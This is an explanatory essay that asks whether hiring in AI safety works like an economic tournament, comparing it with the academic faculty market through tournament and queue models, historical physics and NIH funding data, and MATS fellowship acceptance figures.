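# Is AI safety hiring a tournament? A comparison with the academic faculty market

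## What makes a job market a tournament and not just hard to enter?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of its researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at nonprofits, government institutes and universities. Far more people apply for the field's jobs and training programmes than get in. Academic science has also had a surplus of candidates for decades, because universities train many more researchers than they hire as professors. Some observers think the two surpluses have the same cause.

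The academic job market fits fairly well with what economists call a tournament, a contest in which a limited number of prizes go to those who rank highest against the other entrants, however good the rest are. But many jobs are hard to get without being prizes in a tournament. A long line of applicants can form for at least two other reasons, and extra money for salaries would have a different effect in each case.

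### Two ways into research

The academic path starts with a PhD. The median US science or engineering doctoral graduate of 2024 had spent 5.6 years in the programme, according to *Median years to science and engineering research doctorate* from NCSES, the federal statistics office for science. Graduates usually then do a postdoc, a temporary research position meant for further training. In most fields this is a prerequisite for a faculty job, as the economist Paula Stephan wrote in *Chemistry World*. Those who then win a tenure-track post start on probation. The American Association of University Professors' *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* limits probation to seven years, with a year's notice for anyone the university will not keep. Professors who are kept on then have tenure, and the university may end their appointment before retirement only for adequate cause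 or in a financial emergency. The faculty market is the market for these tenured posts and the tenure-track posts that lead to them.

Most new PhDs do not go straight into a tenure-track job. In 2024, 20,469 of them had a firm US job that was not a postdoc, and another 13,296 had a US postdoc lined up. NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* puts 40% of the non-postdoc jobs in academia, down from 56% in 2004, and another 40% in industry. The academic share covers every kind of university job, so the tenure-track share must be smaller. Permanent posts can be even rarer in other countries. Dirnagl's *#IchbinHannah and the fight for permanent jobs for postdocs* (2022) reported that 90% of academic researchers in Germany are on temporary contracts.

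AI safety has no ladder like this. A newcomer might take an introductory course, then try a weekend hackathon, then do part-time research through SPAR, a programme with more than 200 participants that *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* treats as the default entry point. Fellowships are more selective. They are funded training programmes of about three months in which newcomers do research under a mentor, an established researcher who sets the direction and judges the work. MATS, a large fellowship based in Berkeley and London, gives fellows mentorship, funding, computing power and a community. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* also names fellowships at GovAI, Tarbell and the Future Impact Group. Newcomers then apply to labs, nonprofits, government institutes and universities, though none of the earlier steps is compulsory. The guide *How to be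 an AI safety research engineer* contrasts the field with medicine, where a student can follow a set path to a job, and tells readers to allow about a year to learn the skills and find work.

### Why people reach for the comparison

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn expected to find a job in AI safety easily. He was doing a PhD in machine learning, had read a lot about AI safety, and kept hearing that the field needed more researchers. He applied to the five or six organisations he preferred to working independently. He put his chance at each between 5 and 20%, and his chance of at least one offer at about half. He reached the last stage at several, but none hired him. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), he wrote that the person who got the job had always looked like a clearly better fit.

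In 2023 Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, to work on detecting deception by AI models, and ran its hiring. He found "way more good applicants than positions". He noted that employers in other industries expect to spend the first months teaching a new hire, while AI safety organisations could pick people who would be useful from the first day. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), he guessed that the applicants in a single Apollo round could have staffed a handful of new organisations. *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?* (2023), an outsider's count from May of that year, also suggests that positions were scarce. It found 28 entry-level research and software jobs in the United States on one careers site, in a country with some 65,000 new computer science graduates a year.

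Anyone who had watched a faculty search would recognise this account of AI safety hiring, in which good people compete for few posts and receive polite rejections. But the account describes 2023 and comes mostly from one employer, so it is better at explaining why the comparison caught on than at showing that it is right.

### The tournament model

A vice-president's salary may triple overnight on promotion to president, though nobody believes that the person's skills tripled too. To explain this, Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, proposed a model in which the president's salary is a prize. It need not match what the president produces today, because its purpose is to make everyone lower down work harder for the chance of winning it.

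In their simplest case there are two workers. Each produces an output

q = e + ε,

where e is effort and ε is luck. (Lazear and Rosen write μ for e, and have in mind the skills a person builds up before the contest.) Luck averages zero, has standard deviation σ, and is outside anyone's control. Effort has a cost C(e), and each extra unit costs more than the one before; C'(e) is the cost of the next unit. The employer announces two payments in advance, W1 for the worker with the higher output and W2 for the other. The margin of victory makes no difference.

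A worker who tries slightly harder becomes slightly more likely to win. How much more likely depends on g, the probability density of the difference between the two workers' luck. Winning pays W1 − W2 more than losing, so the gain from one more unit of effort is that spread times g, and a sensible worker keeps going until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. Since the two workers are alike, they settle on the same effort, the difference between their efforts is zero, and the condition becomes

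C'(e) = (W1 − W2)g(0).

The term g(0) measures how often the contest is close enough for a little extra effort to decide it. If luck follows a normal distribution, g(0) = 1/(2σ√π), so more variable luck lowers g(0) and gives contestants less reason to try.

Suppose, for example, that the winner gets $150,000 and the loser $50,000, σ is 10 points of output, and effort costs $50 × e², so that the next point costs $100 × e. Then g(0) is about 0.028, so one more point of effort raises the chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points, which is worth about $2,800 when the spread is $100,000. Each worker therefore stops at about 28 points, at a cost of about $40,000, and still wins only half the time because the other did the same. Halving the spread or doubling σ would halve effort to 14 points. Adding $20,000 to both payments would not change effort.

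In Lazear and Rosen's basic model, the spread between prizes determines how hard people compete, while the level of the prizes affects only whether they enter. Because the model assumes just two contestants, it explains effort but explains little about why a job attracts a crowd of applicants. A later part of the paper comes closer by considering workers who differ in ability and who alone know how able they are. Lazear and Rosen show that the weaker workers also prefer to compete in the strongest league, so employers have to rely on credentials and past performance to keep some of them out.

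Lazear and Rosen also point out that an employer can get the same effort without ranking workers, by paying more to everyone whose output clears a fixed bar. So hard work and a large prize do not by themselves show that a market is a tournament. With a fixed bar, two workers can both succeed or both fail, while a tournament between them always has one winner and one loser. Lazear and Rosen expect tournaments where comparing people costs an employer less than measuring what each one produces, which is why firms typically pay salespeople by output and make executives compete. Research looks more like the executives' case, since a young researcher's lifetime output is hard to measure.

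The contest only works if luck plays a fairly large part. Otherwise the slightest edge in effort would decide the result, and the two workers would have no stable level of effort to choose. People disagree somewhat about how much luck is involved in AI safety hiring. Hobbhahn came to think that interviews involve less luck than he had expected. A MATS mentor who commented on his post called CV screening very noisy, and learned far more about applicants from a ten-hour work task.

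### Two other reasons for a long line

In *Migration, Unemployment and Development* (1970), Harris and Todaro tried to explain why people in tropical Africa kept leaving farms for cities that already had high unemployment. In their model, a politically set minimum wage holds city pay above farm pay, and city jobs go at random to whoever is looking. A migrant's expected income is therefore the city wage multiplied by the share of the city's workforce that has a job. People keep arriving until that expected income falls to what they could earn for certain on the farm.

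Suppose a city job pays $150 a week and farm work pays $100. People move to the city until only two-thirds of its workers have jobs, because the expected city wage is then also $100. With 100 jobs, the city has 150 workers, 50 of them unemployed. If the city adds ten jobs and farm pay stays the same, it grows to 165 workers and unemployment rises to 55, even though each migrant made a reasonable choice. In Harris and Todaro's full model, farm pay rises as people leave, but they still expect one new job to draw more than one migrant.

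The model needs adjusting for job applications, because a migrant gives up the farm wage to wait in the city, while most applicants keep their present job or course and give up only a few evenings. Without the adjustment, a line of 100 people for one post would imply, absurdly, that the job was worth 100 times the sure alternative. For most applicants, the line grows until the chance of success times the gain from the job equals the value of the time it takes to apply. If the job is worth $50,000 more to them than what they have now, and an application takes $500 worth of time, 100 people will apply. A line like that can form whether all 100 could do the job or only three could. It is also compatible with a tournament, because the model explains how many people apply, and the employer may still choose among them by rank.

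The other possibility is a training bottleneck, where employers need more people but cannot train newcomers fast enough. Suppose an organisation has money for ten junior researchers but only two senior researchers, who can each supervise three. It hires six, leaves four salaries unspent, and sends everyone else the same kind of rejection they would get in a tournament. More money for junior salaries would not let it hire anyone else until it had a third supervisor.

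Hobbhahn's 2023 posts contain traces of all three mechanisms. Employers chose the better of several good finalists, which sounds like a tournament. A friend's advice to treat applications as a series of coin flips, each unlikely to come up heads but with a big win if one does, is close to Harris and Todaro's queue. The bottleneck appears in Hobbhahn's guess that there were between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as places, though he admitted to having no solid method for it. The lower figure counts people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one counts people who could do so within half a year, given decent mentorship. For every ten places, there would be 20 people ready to work and another 180 who would first need teaching. The tournament model describes the 20 well enough, but for the 180, a shortage of teachers may matter as much as a shortage of posts.

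Apollo Research has since changed its tone. In a more recent hiring post, it named "having more hands on deck" as the main blocker in its work on monitoring AI systems, and did not ask for a formal AI safety background. A job advert is not neutral evidence, but an employer with money to spend and many ready candidates should not stay short-staffed for long.

### Five tests

Five questions help distinguish a tournament from a market that is just hard to enter. A market that fails either of the first two is not a tournament, even if it has other problems. The next two are about how much the contest harms the people who lose it, and the last is about whether anyone has a reason to keep it going.

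1. Is the number of places fixed? In Lazear and Rosen's contest there is one W1, and a second excellent worker does not create another. Real markets are less rigid, and the period matters. A programme may have a set number of places this spring and twice as many next year, which makes it a contest for this spring's applicants without making the whole field one.

2. Are people chosen by rank and not by a standard? One way to find out is to ask what happens in an unusually strong year. If more people get in, the employer is using a standard; if the same number get in and the cut-off rises, it is using rank. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, models the market for research assistants who hope to enter a PhD programme, where limited places turn each assistant's absolute output into a relative rank. An assistant who produces twice as much is no better placed if every rival has done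 the same. This test overlaps with the one about fixed places, because any employer with more people above the bar than posts to give them must rank them somehow. An employer that leaves a post empty when nobody is good enough is applying a standard.

3. Is the gap between winning and losing large? This is W1 − W2, and it has to include more than salary. Tenure is worth something as security, and many people would take a pay cut to do work they believe in. On the other side, W2 is whatever a loser can get elsewhere, so a contest for a splendid job can have a modest gap if the alternatives are splendid too.

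4. Do entrants sink costs that are worth little elsewhere? Lazear and Rosen have workers invest before they know the result, and the loser does not get the investment back. How much that hurts depends on whether another employer would pay for the same skills. Five or six years of a PhD and then a postdoc is a much larger stake than a three-month fellowship. The comparison is not quite that simple, since some AI safety applicants, Hobbhahn among them, arrive with years of doctoral work behind them as well.

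5. Do incumbents gain from more entrants? This question comes from the academic case and not from the original model. In Lazear and Rosen's version, employers compete for workers and bid up the prizes until they make no profit, so nobody running the contest gets rich from a bigger field. University laboratories work differently. Stephan compares them to a pyramid scheme: professors staff their labs with PhD students and postdocs, who come partly for the prospect of a research career, and the arrangement holds up only while jobs grow fast enough to absorb them. *Navigating the path to a biomedical science career* makes the same point about reform, which has made little headway mainly because the oversupply benefits the most established scientists. Where incumbents do gain in this way, a surplus can last for decades, because the people best placed to end it depend on it for their research.

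## Why do universities train more researchers than they hire, even when budgets grow?

A professor who wins a grant can take on a PhD student within the year. Neither the professor nor the funder can promise that student a tenured post, because universities pay for permanent staff from different money and decide separately how many to hire. This separation causes much of the surplus of academic researchers, and it is also why a bigger research budget can leave the surplus unchanged or increase it.

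### What sets the number of faculty posts

*Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors* (Ghaffarzadegan and Xu, 2018) divides faculty openings into two kinds. Some replace professors who retire, fail to get tenure or take a job elsewhere. The rest are new posts, which a university adds when its capacity grows. Having more PhDs looking for work increases competition for these openings without creating more of them.

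Universities replace professors slowly because those with tenure can stay for decades. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (Roy, Velasco and Edwards, 2024) notes that they have retired much later since 1994, when US universities could no longer make them retire at 70. If a university has 1,000 professors whose careers last 30 years, about 33 retire each year. If they all stay five years longer, nobody retires for five years, and the long-run average falls to about 29 a year.

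New faculty posts depend largely on student numbers and on income the university expects to last. After the Second World War, more than two million veterans entered US higher education, many with GI Bill support, and universities needed people to teach them. Tuition, state funding and endowment income can all support a professor for a career, though none is guaranteed. If a university gives tenure to a 40-year-old who stays until 70 on $150,000 a year, it will pay $4.5 million in salary alone, so a one-year rise in income is a poor reason to offer tenure.

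Universities can also expand teaching without adding tenured posts. Full-time tenured and tenure-track staff fell from 53% of US faculty in 1987 to 32% in 2023, according to American Association of University Professors figures reported by Higher Ed Dive. The rest hold contingent appointments, which are less secure and easier to cut. When Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences recently had to save money, it cut its budgets for non-tenure-track faculty by 25% (Gerstein, 2026, *Harvard FAS Launches 25 Faculty Searches, Loosening Hiring Freeze*).

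### Why grants pay for trainees

Research grants are shorter-term. In US biomedicine, the most important is the R01, which the federal National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives to individual scientists and their teams. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) note in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that postdocs and graduate students do most of the hands-on work in biomedical labs.

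A grant lasts a few years, and the funder may not renew it. The head of a lab can fairly safely offer a PhD place or a two-year postdoc, since the appointment will end at about the same time as the money. The university would have to pay a permanent staff scientist's salary after the grant ran out. Trainees are also cheaper, because they accept lower pay for a chance at a research career.

PhD students leave when they finish, so even a lab that never grows keeps producing new researchers. Suppose a lab always has four PhD students, each of whom stays for six years. Over a 30-year career, its head trains 20 PhDs but needs only one successor. Four permanent staff scientists could do much of the same work without adding anyone to the job market.

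Professors have good reasons to keep their labs full. Freeman and Van Reenen note that renewing an NIH grant is often an unstated condition of tenure at a research university, and a lab needs results to win the renewal. A professor who took fewer students out of concern for their prospects would lose the students' work and hardly change the national market. Warnings have not helped much. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* notes that a 1998 Research Council report called for "restraint" in the growth of life-science graduate numbers. The NIH budget began to double that same year.

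### How many PhDs each professor produces

Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, estimated the size of the surplus using the basic reproductive number, R0, which in epidemiology is the average number of people that one infected person infects. They applied it to professors, who produce PhDs, some of whom become professors and produce more. The simplest calculation divides the number of PhDs awarded in a year by the number of tenured and tenure-track faculty, then multiplies the result by the length of a career, which Roy and colleagues take to be 20 years.

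US engineering professors each trained an average of 7.8 PhD graduates over their careers. If the number of faculty posts stays the same, only one of those graduates can take over the professor's job, so there are posts for about 12.8% of engineering PhDs.

That percentage is an upper limit on the share of graduates who could get faculty jobs in the field, and was not calculated by tracking their careers. It doesn't account for graduates who don't want a faculty job or for foreign-trained researchers who compete for one. Discover magazine objected to the first omission because a field that many people choose to leave can have an R0 well above 1 without disappointing anyone.

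The objection is fair and changes the figure quite a lot. If half of engineering PhDs wanted a faculty post, there would be room for about 26% of those who did. If only a third wanted one, there would be room for about 38%, so most would still not get one. Surveys suggest the true share who want a post is around this range. *We Know the Ph.D. Job Market Is Broken* (Gunaratne and Pizarro Milian, 2026) cites Canadian data in which more than half of PhD students in most fields outside health began their programmes hoping to become professors. Roy and colleagues cite an international *Nature* survey in which fewer than half of graduate students wanted a long-term academic career.

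Roy and colleagues repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021. The share of engineering PhDs for whom there was room fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014, then settled between 11.3% and 12%. The share fell because each professor was producing more PhDs, and the method doesn't take into account how much hiring took place in those years. The share also varied widely by field. Over the whole period, a professor of metallurgical and materials engineering produced 15.4 PhDs, which leaves room for about 6% of them, while a professor in a general engineering department produced 3.9, which leaves room for about 26%.

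Studies that follow actual graduates give broadly similar results:

- In the United States, about 14% of biology PhDs, 21% of physics PhDs and 23% of chemistry PhDs had a tenure-track post five to six years after graduating, according to older data in *Predicting academic career outcomes by predoctoral publication record*.
- In Canada, Gunaratne and Pizarro Milian report that about 15% of PhDs are full-time professors three years after graduating.
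- At one leading Canadian university the share was higher. *The 10,000 PhDs project at the University of Toronto* looked up people who had graduated between 2000 and 2015 and found that 26% were tenure-track professors in 2016.
- In Germany, *Sure you are ready?* cites a rough estimate, and not a count of graduates, of 7% in mathematics and the natural sciences and 20% in engineering.

These percentages also include people who never applied for a faculty job, so they are not success rates for applicants. Only a minority of each group became professors, from 7% to 26%.

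### What growth does to the odds

All of Larson and colleagues' arithmetic assumes that the number of posts stays the same. Growth changes it a great deal. Suppose a field has F professors, each of whom trains n PhDs over a career of T years, and the number of posts grows at a yearly rate g. Each year the field produces nF/T new PhDs. It needs F/T of them to replace professors who leave and another gF to fill new posts. The share who can get posts is therefore

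(F/T + gF) / (nF/T) = (1 + gT)/n.

The table uses 7.8 PhDs per professor. The 30-year column fits someone who becomes a professor in their thirties and stays, while the other column uses the shorter average from Roy and colleagues.

| Yearly growth in faculty posts | Share who can get posts, 30-year careers | Share who can get posts, 20-year careers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 13% |
| 5% | 32% | 26% |
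| 20% | 90% | 64% |

The formula slightly overstates the share of new researchers who can get faculty jobs in growing fields. It assumes that one professor in 30 leaves every year, but a faculty that has been growing quickly is mostly young and loses fewer people to retirement. If everyone served exactly 30 years, the share would be about 25% at 5% growth and 77% at 20%. Even so, a field that trains nearly eight successors for every professor can seem to have almost no surplus as long as it grows fast enough. This would apply to a young field like AI safety as much as to an old one.

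No field can long sustain the growth needed to give every graduate a faculty post. If careers last 30 years, the number of posts would have to rise by about 23% a year, doubling roughly every three and a half years. The new professors would also train students, so the yearly number of PhDs would double just as often.

When growth stops, the people already in training are hurt most. A hypothetical field with 1,000 professors, growing at 20% a year, produces 260 PhDs a year and has about 233 openings. If the field then stays the same size, openings fall to 33 a year, even though no professor loses a job. The students who will graduate over the next six years have already started, so about 1,560 will finish while 200 posts open. Only about 13% of them can get a post, compared with about 90% of graduates when they enrolled.

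People who don't get a faculty post one year often try again the next, so the number of applicants grows. *Market share and recent hiring trends in anthropology faculty positions* gives the example of a field with 100 faculty jobs a year and 500 new PhDs a year who all want one. After five years, up to 2,000 people are still looking. Something like this followed the recession of 2007 to 2009. In anthropology, 591 people who graduated from 2004 to 2009 got faculty posts, compared with 304 who graduated from 2010 to 2014. These totals exaggerate the fall, because the earlier group covers six graduating years instead of five and had longer to find work, but the yearly average still dropped from about 99 to 61.

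### The physics boom and its collapse

US physics went through the whole cycle after the Second World War. Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, found that the yearly number of new physics PhDs doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951, compared with about every 13 years before the war. The number of universities granting physics PhDs rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970, or about 5% a year, not counting growth within departments.

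Most of the money came from the military. Kaiser's lecture slides, *Cold War Classroom* (2020), put the military's share of academic physics research funding at 96% in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Fear of the Soviet Union then brought in more. A careful study had suggested that the Soviets were producing two to three times as many science and engineering graduates as the United States, but only if the count included agriculture and health and excluded science and mathematics. Newspapers and officials repeated the ratio without these conditions. In physics, the same study's tables showed the United States ahead by two to one.

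After the Soviets launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year. American universities had been producing only about 2,500 PhDs a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. The fellowships funded students' training but not their later employment, which depended on a job market that was then very good. Until the mid-1960s, more employers than job seekers registered with the American Institute of Physics's placement service.

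That changed within a few years. Optica, the optics society, records 253 advertised jobs and nearly 1,000 applicants at the American Physical Society's annual meeting in 1968. Kaiser reports that 1,053 physicists registered for 53 jobs in 1971. These figures cover one placement service and include work outside universities, so they don't measure unemployment among physicists. But the number of applicants per job rose from about 4 to about 20, and that increase is too large to be explained by how the service counted.

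Defence officials had begun to doubt that basic research at universities was worth the money, and protesters wanted the military off campus. The government also stopped exempting graduate students from the draft, then cut defence and education spending in the early 1970s.

The number of new physics PhDs kept rising until 1971, even though job seekers already outnumbered jobs by four to one in 1968. The growth arithmetic predicts such a delay. By 1980 the number had fallen 47% from its peak, compared with 8% for PhDs in all fields.

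Economists often explain such swings with the cobweb model. High pay attracts students, who all graduate a few years later and push pay down, which discourages the next group. Kaiser doubts that this explains science, because forecasts based on the model have repeatedly failed. He instead calls the episode a speculative bubble, in which hype attracted money and students, and their arrival seemed to confirm the hype. The two accounts give different reasons why people expected the boom to last. In both, long training makes the mistake hard to correct, since a student who has spent four years on a PhD cannot easily change plans when job prospects worsen.

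This happened again after 1986, when the National Science Foundation began warning, based on projections that left out demand, that the United States would be short 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010. The number of physics PhDs awarded rose almost to its old peak and then fell 26% by 2002, while PhD-level scientists and mathematicians faced double-digit unemployment.

Physics is evidence that universities don't keep overproducing researchers regardless of conditions. Physics training shrank by almost half after the jobs and federal money disappeared. But this took about a decade, and departments got smaller only after students stayed away.

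### Doubling the NIH budget

Physics shows what happens when funding stops, while biomedicine suggests that more funding doesn't eliminate the surplus of researchers. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress roughly doubled the NIH budget, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. After consumer-price inflation, the rise was 76%, compared with 40% over the previous decade.

Freeman and Van Reenen found that while the budget grew by about 14% a year during the doubling, the number of full-time senior faculty in the life sciences rose by 13% over the whole period, or about 2.5% a year. The g in the growth formula is growth in posts, not money, so the doubling could do little for a trainee's chances of a permanent job. The number of postdocs in biology rose by 18%, and much of the increase came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also trained abroad. American labs could therefore add junior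 researchers faster than American universities could produce them.

The imbalance existed before the budget doubling. The ratio of postdocs to tenured life-science professors rose from 0.54 in 1987 to 0.77 in 1999, when the new money had barely arrived. About three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs in the 1970s, but by the 2000s Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30% to find positions in academic research. Their evidence better supports the claim that a large increase in funding failed to fix the surplus than the claim that it caused it.

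Records of R01 and similar grants show that little of the increase reached newcomers. The 2006 budget figure is calculated from the yearly growth rates after 2003.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH budget | about $14bn | about $27bn | about $28bn |
| Applications from people without a previous grant | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Their success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
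| Success rate of previously funded applicants | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

While the budget doubled, awards to first-time winners rose by only 11%. Applications rose by 23%, so newcomers' success rate fell slightly. By 2006 fewer newcomers were winning grants than before the doubling began.

Much of the money went into bigger grants. Between 1997 and 2003, the average award for a new project rose by 59%, from about $217,000 to $345,000, while the number of such awards rose by 30%. Together, these increases doubled spending on new projects. Bigger grants let existing labs hire more people without giving those people labs of their own.

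Most first-time applicants were newly hired assistant professors, because postdocs rarely apply for R01s. The table therefore mostly describes people who already had a faculty post and needed a grant to keep it. Postdocs still seeking a faculty post had worse prospects than these percentages suggest.

After 2003 the budget hardly grew in cash terms, and by 2007 inflation had made it worth 6.6% less than in 2004. Researchers responded by applying more often. The average number of submissions behind each new award rose from 1.7 in 2003 to 2.1 in 2007, which made more work for applicants and reviewers without producing more grants. Repeat applications therefore account for some of the fall in success rates, but not most of it. Even counting each person once, the share of newcomers who won a grant in a given year fell from 22.8% in 2003 to 16.6% in 2006.

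Freeman and Van Reenen explain the squeeze with a model that economists normally use for investment in machinery. The number of working scientists this year, K(t), equals last year's number minus those who left, plus the newly trained people who join, I(t):

K(t) = (1 − δ)K(t − 1) + I(t),

where δ is the share who leave each year. To keep the workforce at a steady size, a field only has to replace its leavers. To expand, it has to recruit many more people for a while and then cut back when it reaches its new size.

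Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists, 3% of whom leave each year, so it recruits 30 annually. It then adds 100 posts a year for five years. Recruitment jumps to 130 in the first year and reaches 142 in the fifth. In the sixth year the field has 1,500 scientists and needs only 45 recruits. Openings have fallen by two-thirds without a budget cut, just as people who trained during the expansion start looking for jobs. The NIH made the shortage of posts worse by letting its real budget shrink after its expansion, but there would have been too many candidates even with a stable budget.

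Freeman and Van Reenen therefore recommend slower, steadier budget growth, with bridge funding for researchers when that growth levels off. They would also favour younger applicants over equally good older ones, because younger researchers have more years left to use what they learn. The average first-time R01 winner was almost 43 by 2005, up from about 35 in 1970. This age had been rising for decades, so they do not blame the doubling of the NIH budget, but they note that the NIH did not use the new money to reverse the trend.

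### The faculty market in 2025 and 2026

US universities awarded 58,131 research doctorates in 2024, of which 45,929 were in science and engineering, NCSES reports. The science and engineering total has risen by 65% since 2004, while the number in other subjects has fallen by 15%. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of new PhDs with a firm job or postdoc fell in every broad field of science and engineering, including by six percentage points in the physical sciences and in mathematics. Among those with a job other than a postdoc, the academic share rose in nearly all of these fields. Weaker hiring by companies may explain some of that rise, since industry's share had been falling since at least 2022.

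These graduates finished before the federal funding cuts of 2025. Harvard froze faculty hiring that spring in response to the cuts, and its Faculty of Arts and Sciences later halved its PhD admissions. In October 2026 the Faculty announced 25 tenure-track searches and raised PhD admissions to 80% of their historic level. Gerstein attributes this largely to donors, who gave roughly $800 million in fiscal year 2026, and to earlier savings. The Faculty still has a $365 million deficit, and its dean promised further hiring only "as resources allow".

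Few universities can raise money on that scale. The University of Oregon is preparing to cut more than 100 jobs to deal with a $65 million deficit. *Personnel Cuts Impact Both Public and Private Campuses* (Moody, 2026) describes smaller cuts at other public and private institutions.

*Job market update, fall 2026* (Deal, 2026) tracked professor-track jobs advertised on Linguist List, the main noticeboard for linguists, between July 1 and November 15. It was the third-worst start to an academic year on record, after 2020 and 2025, and only slightly better than 2025. Postings had already been falling for ten years, mainly in North America and the UK, so federal cuts cannot be the whole cause. Linguistics is a small field and may not represent others, but Gunaratne and Pizarro Milian also see little reason to expect faculty hiring to recover while budgets are tightening.

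Harvard's smaller PhD intake is a partial exception to the rule that universities keep training people whatever the job market. When a university funds doctoral students itself, their cost strains its budget in a bad year, a pressure that a professor with a federal grant does not face. Admitting fewer students now will not help people who are about to graduate, and it will not reduce competition for faculty posts until the early 2030s.

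Demand can also rise sharply in one specialty while the wider field has few jobs. Palmer (2026), in *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*, found universities competing for philosophers who specialise in AI, although the overall humanities market may be bleaker than ever. Harvard's science division is running at least five searches related to AI. A student who started a philosophy PhD six years ago could hardly have planned for this demand.

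### Computer science as the contrast

Computer science has grown enormously, but it has room for only a slightly larger share of its PhDs than engineering as a whole. Roy and colleagues' figures for 2018 to 2021 imply faculty posts for about 12 to 13% of computer science PhDs, compared with 11.5% across engineering. Departments grew, but they also trained many more people. Computing's share of all US doctorates rose from 2% in 2004 to 5% in 2024.

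A biologist who wants to keep doing research will often take a postdoc and wait, while a computer scientist is more likely to have the option of a job in industry. NCSES found that among computing PhDs who took a US job other than a postdoc, the academic share fell from 53% in 2004 to 28% in 2024, and around half or more now go into industry. How much someone loses by missing out on an academic job depends a good deal on the pay gap between a postdoc and an industry job.

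Computer science also shows how student numbers affect faculty posts. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers PhD-granting departments in the United States and Canada. Among departments that reported in both years, master's enrolment fell by 24.9%, from 59,107 to 44,363, and the association warns that this will immediately reduce departments' income. In the departments it follows over time, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% and the number of full professors by 5.4%. Departments still expect to hire about 11.5% more assistant professors next year, but they may have trouble doing so if fee income does not recover.

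Students still want to do PhDs. International applications to computing PhD programmes rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025, and domestic applications by 44%, according to the Computing Research Association, though some of the increase may come from the same people applying to more programmes. Departments are now admitting fewer doctoral students, but the number of students finishing computing PhDs is at a record high, and the association does not expect it to fall until the early 2030s.

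## How many of AI safety's applicants could do the work?

The surplus in academic science can be counted in finished PhDs, each held by someone whom examiners have already passed as a researcher. AI safety has no equivalent measure. Its best-known figures are acceptance rates, which compare the number of places with the number of people who filled in a form, and don't show how many of the rejected applicants were good enough.

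### Acceptance rates

Acceptance rates are low. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, put its rate at 33% in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and at 4.3% in summer 2025. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* estimates a 3.5% rate for its nine-week research fellowship in London, and Pivotal called 3% typical when recruiting for summer 2026. Part-time remote programmes are easier to enter. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag reported a rate of around 18% at one of them, SPAR, in autumn 2025.

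Boyd Kane, who was about to start at MATS, cited a new Anthropic fellow's announcement that the company had picked 32 fellows from over 2,000 applications. Kane gave the acceptance rate as "less than 1.3%", but 32 out of 2,000 is 1.6%, so the announcement supports only "less than 1.6%".

The acceptance rate also depends on who counts as an applicant. Kidd's 4.3% includes everyone who began an application in summer 2025, while the rate among people who completed every stage was about 7%. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 completed applications for that round. At those rates, that would mean about 100 places and about 2,400 people who began an application.

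Completed applications to MATS rose from 878 for the winter 2024–25 cohort to 2,210 for summer 2026, but this overstates the growth in interest. The 878 was a low point (the round before had 1,184), and the 2,210 seems to include everyone who submitted the first form. If so, it should be compared with the 2,400 who began an application for summer 2025, and interest hardly changed in a year. MATS's acceptance rate for summer 2026 was 5.7%, slightly higher than Kidd's figure of 4.3%.

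Programmes have also added places. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. According to a guess in its guide, acceptance rates across the field had stayed roughly level for two years because capacity kept up with interest. In 2026 MATS moved to three fellowships a year, so someone who keeps applying now has a better chance of getting in than the odds in any one round suggest.

### The summer 2026 MATS funnel

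The best evidence on who gets turned away comes from MATS (2026), a set of 31 short, unsigned analyses of the MATS programme's selection process, dated 10 May. They use the programme's application records, mentors' ratings and alumni data, and recommend changes for the autumn round, so they are almost certainly MATS's own internal work. They also mention an instructions file of the kind that Anthropic's coding agent reads, which suggests that AI did some of the analysis.

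Applicants first described their background and motivation, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. A language model then scored the rest. For the empirical track, by far the largest, half the score was for research skills, 35% for technical ability and 15% for soft skills. Applicants who passed chose which mentor groups to apply to, and each group ranked the people it wanted. The table uses the counts in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and the last column is calculated from those counts by division.

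| Stage | People | Share of applicants | People per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | 17.5 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 15.8 |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% | 6.4 |
| Got a test, an interview or other interest from mentors | 519 | 23.6% | 4.1 |
| Appeared on at least one ranked list | 189 | 8.6% | 1.5 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 1.0 |

MATS had 17 applicants for every offer, but only 1.5 who were on at least one mentor group's list. The 63 people who were listed but didn't get an offer went on the waitlist. If being listed means that a mentor would have been happy to supervise the person, then for every two offers there was one more person whom MATS demonstrably wanted but could not take.

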